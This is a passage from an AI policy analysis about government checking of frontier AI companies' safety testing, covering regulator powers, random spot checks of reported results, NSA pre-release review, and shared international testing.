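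They pair these duties with rewards such as tax credits, preference in government purchasing and some protection from lawsuits. They would let CAISSI hire faster and pay more, and would bring together experts from the health, energy, defence and intelligence agencies inside it. Their list of powers includes fines but not an explicit power to block a release. This omission is surprising given how worried they are about catastrophe, because a fine comes after the model is already public.

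Spot checks can make company testing fairly trustworthy at low cost. If officials repeat a random fifth of a company's tests, they have an 89% chance of catching a company that misreported ten results (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but only a 20% chance if it misreported one. Repeating tests also can't reveal a danger that the company never tested for, so officials would still need their own experts and ideas for tests.

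It also matters who does the checking. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency before release, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). The agency is a sensible choice for cyber-attacks, but it would need help from biologists and chemists elsewhere in government to judge most CBRN risks.

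Shared international testing would spread the cost and make it harder for one government to suppress a result. Ten countries could split the cost of repeating the $1.9 million laboratory trial and pay $190,000 each. OpenAI wants the existing network of AI safety institutes to develop common methods. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) repeats Altman's suggestion of a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and give participating countries and companies access to the technology if they followed the rules.

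A forum led by one country would be influenced by that country's politics, and members that depended on that country for access to AI might hesitate to contradict it. A looser arrangement, in which several institutes agreed on a study and each had the right to publish the results, would be less vulnerable to these pressures. It would work best for harmless laboratory tasks and public benchmarks, since allies could share them without revealing weapons secrets. Each country would still need its own experts for classified tests.

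Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also want the United States to hold a structured dialogue with China about reducing risks from AI-enabled biotechnology. The two countries are unlikely to exchange sensitive questions about biological weapons, but they could more easily agree on how to run a safe novice trial or what a developer should test before giving a model away.
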